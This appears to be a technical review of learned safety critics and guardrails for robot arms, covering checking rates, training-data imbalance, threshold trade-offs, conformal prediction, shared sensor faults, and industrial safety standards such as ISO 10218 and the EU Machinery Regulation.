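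Learning at a high decision rate is difficult because many decisions separate an action from its result. A ten-second task contains 50 decisions at five a second but 5,000 at 500 a second. A given discount factor also covers less time when the steps are shorter. With a factor of 0.99, a reward one second away keeps 95% of its value at five decisions a second and less than 1% at 500. A safety critic that treated every control cycle as a step would have the same problem and need a discount factor much closer to 1 than *Bresa*'s.

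Holt and colleagues therefore train the fast layer with *evolution strategies*, which make small random changes to a network and favour those that improve its score over a whole episode. This avoids having to work out which of the thousands of commands earned the reward. The slow layer learns by ordinary reinforcement learning.

*EvoControl* earned more reward than existing methods, particularly in tasks that require fast reactions for safety. Holt and colleagues tested it on about a dozen simulated tasks and on real robots. The results support the idea that a learned fast layer can be useful. They are not evidence for a separate safety critic, because both layers of *EvoControl* serve the task and the main results measure reward rather than safety violations.

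### Slow checks can also work

Two of the strongest learned filters from 2026, *FAITH* by Zhang, Singh and colleagues and the robot-hand filter tested by Chuang and colleagues, check no more often than the task policy acts. The hand's policy and filter both run only 20 times a second.

The hand can manage with a check every 50 milliseconds partly because little can change in that time. Its controller moves each joint's target by at most 0.09 radians, or about 5 degrees, per decision. A 3 cm push by a stiff arm changes the situation much more. The useful measure is therefore how much the danger can grow between checks, which depends on the robot's speed, stiffness, action size and checking rate. A designer can shorten the actions instead of adding a faster loop, but the task policy then has to make more decisions.

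### An experiment that would isolate speed

Besides checking more often, *Bresa* differs from its baseline in several ways. It can carry out part of an action, it stores the movement the robot made instead of the one the policy chose, and its critic learns from data with many short moves. When Zhang and colleagues instead pretrained the critic on evenly distributed move lengths, as in their earlier work, learning became significantly worse. They don't say which mix of data the baseline used.

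To separate these effects, researchers could train one task policy, critic and recovery policy, then freeze all three. They could run this same system with a check before every small move, every second move, every fifth move, or only once per action. Each check would judge the movement up to the next check, so the critic's training data would need to include moves of all these lengths. The starting positions and random disturbances would be identical across settings, so that only the checking rate changed.

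A second set of runs would keep the rate fixed and delay the critic's measurements by 10, 20 or 50 milliseconds, to distinguish frequent checks from fast ones. Two further comparisons would test other explanations:

- A fixed force limit, checked at the same rate, would show what the learned critic adds.
- Interruptions at random moments, as frequent as *Bresa*'s reflexes, would show how much of the benefit comes simply from shorter actions.

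Researchers would need about 2,300 independent runs per setting to reliably distinguish a violation rate of 1% from one of 2%. That many runs is practical only in simulation. On a real arm, they could instead record the peak force in every run, which is informative even when no violation occurs.

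## Can a learned safety critic be trusted?

A robot that checks every small move can still hit a wall if its safety critic underestimates the danger. The critic's estimates come from recorded examples, so their accuracy depends on which violations the recordings contain and whether the robot later meets similar situations. Engineers can make a critic more cautious, but the published tests are far too small to show that a critic could protect people on its own.

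### What a critic learns from

In the *SRL-VIC* recordings, 185 of 40,018 moves (0.5%) caused a violation. A critic that rated every move as safe would be right 99.5% of the time and miss every violation. The share was 12% (6,034 of 50,000) in the *Bresa* recordings and 3.4% (1,363 of 40,000) in Zhang's later work on energy limits, which used a force limit of 40 newtons. These shares depend on the script and the force limit, so they don't measure how dangerous the maze is.

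*Bresa*'s recordings also had to favour short moves, because the critic evaluates 0.2-unit moves in the navigation task. If a script drew lengths evenly between 0 and 3 units, only about 7% would be that short. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave each recorded move a 25% chance of being cut to 0.2 units. In the maze, they drew lengths from a distribution that favours short moves, so about 45% were under 1 cm instead of a third.

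They also discarded safe moves from the navigation data until violations made up at least 5%. This gives the critic enough examples of danger, but it can inflate its risk estimates. Suppose 1% of the original moves caused a violation. Reaching 5% would mean discarding about four in five safe moves. A kind of move that causes a violation one time in ten would then go from nine safe examples per violation to fewer than two. The critic would learn a risk of about 37% instead of 10%, which is above *Bresa*'s 30% threshold for that task. Later training on unfiltered experience should reduce the error.

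Recordings from real robots often have too few violations, because operators step in before anything breaks. Xue and colleagues point out that the last state before such a rescue is recorded as safe, even if the robot could no longer have avoided a collision by itself. They removed all violations from the training data for 17 simulated tasks and trained the existing method *FISOR* on the rest. It exceeded the safety limit in all 17 tasks, but met it in 15 when they added imagined violations. The average reward also fell from 0.50 to 0.14, on a scale where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest rewards in the recordings, so the robots became safer partly by doing much less of their task.

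### Missed dangers and false alarms

A *missed danger* is a dangerous action that the critic allows, and a *false alarm* is a safe action that it rejects. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more dangers. In this invented example, a robot proposes 10,000 moves, of which 50 are dangerous, about the same share as in the *SRL-VIC* recordings:

| Threshold | Dangers caught | Dangers missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
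|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 45 | 5 | 498 | 8% |
| 0.45 | 40 | 10 | 199 | 17% |
| 0.60 | 35 | 15 | 100 | 26% |

At a threshold of 0.30, the critic catches 90% of dangerous moves and wrongly rejects 5% of safe ones. Yet 11 in 12 alarms are false, because safe moves outnumber dangerous ones by 199 to 1. Raising the threshold to 0.60 avoids about 400 false alarms but misses ten more dangerous moves. That might be a good trade-off in a maze, where a false alarm wastes a little time and a missed danger bends a peg, but it would be a bad one when the robot is next to a person.

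Frequent checks create more opportunities for false alarms. If each of the 15 small moves in a safe action has a 1% chance of a false alarm, and the errors are independent, the reflex interrupts 14% of safe actions. Neighbouring moves are similar, so their errors are probably correlated, which would make the real figure lower.

*Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics* (Chen and Nan, 2026), a master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology, shows the trade-off between safety and task completion. It applied *Recovery RL* to a simulated arm that had to move an object past a wall. With a threshold of 0.5, the arm collided in 6% of episodes but never completed the task. With 0.8, it completed 92% of episodes but collided in 97%. Chen and Nan trained the system with the threshold at 0.5 and changed it afterwards, so a system trained at 0.8 might have done better.

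### Why estimates turn out too optimistic

A neural network produces an estimate for any input, including situations unlike anything in its training data. The critic can overestimate or underestimate risk in those situations, but a search for safe actions tends to select the ones whose risk the critic underestimates.

Suppose ten possible moves all have a true risk of 0.40, and the critic's estimates vary randomly around that value with a standard deviation of 0.10. The lowest of the ten estimates will average about 0.25. With a threshold of 0.30, the robot will usually find a move that looks acceptable, even though all ten are too risky. A recovery policy trained directly against the critic can exploit the same errors.

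One remedy is to train two critics and use the higher estimate. If their errors are independent, the lowest of the ten combined estimates averages about 0.33, which is above the threshold. Chen and Nan use this method for collision risk and also treat strong disagreement between the two networks as a reason to intervene. The protection is weaker if both networks learn from the same data, because they may make the same mistakes.

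Xue and colleagues apply the idea to predictions of the robot's motion. They train several motion models and assume the most dangerous outcome any of them predicts. They compared the resulting classifications with those of a critic trained on many real violations. Their method almost never classified a state as safe when that critic classified it as unsafe, so most of its errors were false alarms.

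Engineers can also set the threshold from data that the critic has not trained on. *Conformal prediction* does this with a statistical guarantee. To miss at most 5% of dangers, an engineer would:

1. collect dangerous moves that played no part in training;
2. sort them by the critic's estimate, from lowest to highest;
3. place the threshold just below the estimate at position 0.05 × (number of moves + 1), rounded down.

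With 185 dangerous moves, that is the ninth-lowest estimate. The estimate for a new dangerous move is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 185, so the chance that it falls below the ninth is at most 9/186, or 4.8%. To guarantee a miss rate of 0.1%, the engineer would need at least 999 dangerous moves.

The guarantee assumes that new dangers resemble the collected ones. It can fail when the task policy changes, when the robot enters a new maze, or when the critic moves from simulation to hardware. It also limits only missed dangers, so a poor critic could satisfy it by rejecting almost everything.

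Some problems need better experience, such as *FAITH*'s practice with its backup policy, rather than a better threshold. No threshold helps when there is no early sign of danger, as with many of the robot hand's drops.

### A guardrail for a policy that engineers can't retrain

Chen and Nan designed their safety filter, which they call a *guardrail*, for a finished task policy whose inner workings are inaccessible, perhaps because another company supplied it. A competent policy rarely comes close to danger, so they trained the critic on normal, random and cautious behaviour, as well as deliberate collisions.

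The critic receives a few measurements, chiefly the direction of the nearest obstacle and how fast the robot is approaching it. It estimates both the risk of a collision and a "soft" cost, which rises as the robot gets close to an obstacle or heads towards one. For each proposed action, the guardrail then works as follows:

1. If the robot is not moving towards the nearest obstacle, it accepts the action.
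2. If the obstacle is very close and the collision risk is high, a recovery policy adds a correction that moves the robot away.
3. Otherwise, it looks for a safer action close to the proposed one if the collision risk is high, if a moderate risk coincides with a high soft cost, or if the two critics disagree strongly.
4. It uses the safer action only if the estimated risk falls by a set margin. If not, the original action goes ahead.

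The last rule keeps interventions small, but it means the robot can carry out an action that the critic rates as dangerous.

Chen and Nan tested the guardrail only in simulation:

| Task | Collided, policy alone | Collided, with guardrail | Completed, policy alone | Completed, with guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 58.7% | 29.0% | 94.0% | 94.3% |
| Large maze | 65.3% | 41.3% | 82.0% | 81.3% |
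| Arm reaching past an obstacle | 70% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Arm moving an object past a wall | 94.0% | 13.3% | 90.0% | 95.3% |

In the wall task, the guardrail also helped the arm finish, because without it the arm sometimes got stuck against the wall. Small corrections and recovery worked best together. The arm avoided collisions in 130 of 150 episodes when the guardrail used both, compared with 108 when it used recovery alone.

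These are large improvements without retraining, but the guardrail still allowed a collision in two of every five episodes in the large maze. When Chen and Nan added a narrow wall that the system had not encountered before, the guardrail reduced collisions from 70% to 44%, about as much as in the familiar maze. Measuring danger relative to the nearest obstacle probably helped. When they briefly forced the robot towards danger, the guardrail reduced collisions only from 78% to 66%.

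The maze figures are averages of three training runs, but each arm result comes from a single run. For the reaching task, the thesis counts any distance of 20 mm or less as a collision, yet reports no collisions and an average minimum clearance of 13.2 mm, so the collision threshold and the clearance figure can't both use the same measure of distance.

Successful interventions can also make a critic less accurate if it keeps learning. Suppose half of all unprotected approaches to a corner end in a collision, and the guardrail prevents nine out of ten of these collisions. In the new data, only 5% of approaches will end in a collision. The critic may then learn to rate the corner as safe and stop intervening there. Chen and Nan compare this to medical records in which a successful treatment makes a severe illness look harmless. They keep some of the original recordings in each training batch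 so that the critic continues to train on examples of collisions, but they did not measure whether this prevents the problem.

### Real sensors and shared faults

Chen and Nan's simulator supplied exact distances, but on a real robot, delays and measurement errors would shift the point at which an action becomes dangerous. Retraining with noisy force readings helped *SRL-VIC* on the real arm. But *SRL-VIC* and *Bresa* both report no violations in their real-arm trials, so those trials don't show how many dangers the critic misses on hardware.

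A better test would run the critic without letting it intervene, on a soft, slow arm that can hit things harmlessly. Engineers could then compare its alarms with the measured contact forces to count missed dangers and false alarms.

A separate safety critic is also not fully independent of the task policy if both rely on the same sensors. In *SRL-VIC*, both use the force sensor at the arm's tip, and in *Bresa*, both receive the same twelve measurements. If the force sensor sticks at zero while the peg presses on a wall, the task policy may keep pushing and the critic may fail to detect the danger. Training with noise prepares the networks for readings that fluctuate around the true value, but not for a sensor that has stopped responding.

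Faults that affect both the task policy and the safety critic can cause more dangerous moves than their independent errors do. Suppose the policy proposes a dangerous move once in 1,000 actions, and the critic misses one in 100 of those moves. If their errors are independent, one dangerous move gets through per 100,000 actions. Now add a sensor fault that misleads both networks once in 10,000 actions and always causes a dangerous move. About 11 dangerous moves then get through per 100,000 actions, and improving the critic would prevent almost none of the extra ten.

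Chen and Nan suggest that a guardrail could stop dangerous commands even if an attacker took over the task policy. That works only if the guardrail's measurements remain correct. A contact-rich robot could compare its force sensor's readings with a force estimate from its joint motors, using methods like those Haddadin and colleagues survey. A large disagreement would be a reason to stop, regardless of the critic's estimate.

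### What industrial safety rules require

ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, specifies functions that a robot's control system must perform reliably. Its 2025 edition gives each function a default *performance level*, on a scale from a (lowest) to e (highest). IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, written by a member of the ISO robotics committee, lists these examples:

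| Safety function | Result | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Ends all hazardous machine functions | c |
| Protective stop | Ends the hazardous functions that a protective device is meant to control | d |
| Reduced speed | Keeps the speed at or below a limit of no more than 250 mm per second | d |

A person triggers an emergency stop, usually by pressing a button, while a device such as a light curtain triggers a protective stop automatically. Designers can depart from the default levels if they do a more comprehensive risk assessment, and very weak robots usually need only level b. The new edition also includes the force and pressure limits for contact with people that were previously in ISO/TS 15066.

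The required reliability is far beyond what robot-learning experiments can demonstrate. *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, from the automation company KEBA, lists fewer than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour as one of the permitted options, which is about one failure in 258 years of continuous operation. Engineers would need about 770 years of operation without a dangerous failure to demonstrate this by testing alone at 95% confidence.

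For conventional safety electronics, engineers calculate such figures from the known failure rates of their components. This doesn't work for a critic's misjudgements, because the network can underestimate a danger even when the processor running it works perfectly.

European law nevertheless allows for learned safety functions. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), includes software in its definition of a safety component. It defines a safety function as one that helps carry out a measure to eliminate or reduce a risk, and whose failure could increase that risk. A critic can therefore perform a safety function if the manufacturer relies on it to protect people. The regulation exempts machinery specially designed for research and temporary laboratory use, but that exemption wouldn't cover an ordinary commercial robot.

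Some learned components also need approval from an independent body. According to a European Parliament summary, these include machine-learning safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". That clearly covers a critic that keeps learning while the robot is in use, but it may not cover one that stops learning before the robot is sold.

The rules are still changing. According to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the regulation applies from 20 January 2027. A July 2026 amendment requires the European Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI systems in machinery, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The law permits a learned safety function in principle, but manufacturers don't yet have a settled way to show that one is good enough.

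### Placing a critic above a certified stop

*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment. The conventional approach is easier to certify because protecting people does not depend on the critic. A robot could keep its task policy, critic and recovery policy, and add a certified layer beneath them that limits speed and force and triggers protective stops regardless of what the learned parts command.

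The certified layer needs its own sensors and must be able to override both the recovery policy and the task policy. Even a simple layer can limit the damage. In the previous section's impact example, going from 100 mm per second to the 250 mm per second limit would raise the peak force from 45 to about 112 newtons. That force is too high for the maze, but the speed limit holds however badly the critic performs. The critic should keep the robot well within such limits so that protective stops are rare.

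The two layers can conflict, because a protective stop also halts the recovery policy, which may have been about to free a jammed peg or a trapped hand. Designers therefore have to set the critic's threshold low enough for recovery to finish before the robot reaches the certified limit, and accept the extra false alarms this causes.

Supporters of learned critics can reply that a safety module does not need a proof to reduce harm. Suppose a robot meets 1,000 dangerous situations a year, and its certified stop fails to prevent an injury in 1% of them, which means ten injuries. If a critic resolves 800 of the situations earlier, the stop handles only 200, and at the same 1% failure rate injuries fall to two. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because the critic is likely to miss the sudden situations, which are also the hardest for the stop.

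The argument also assumes that the critic creates no new dangers. A robot moving away from one obstacle may hit another, so the certified limits have to apply to recovery moves too. The owner may also respond to the extra safety by running the robot faster. If the critic halves the number of collisions and the owner then doubles the robot's speed, each remaining impact has twice the peak force in the simple spring model.
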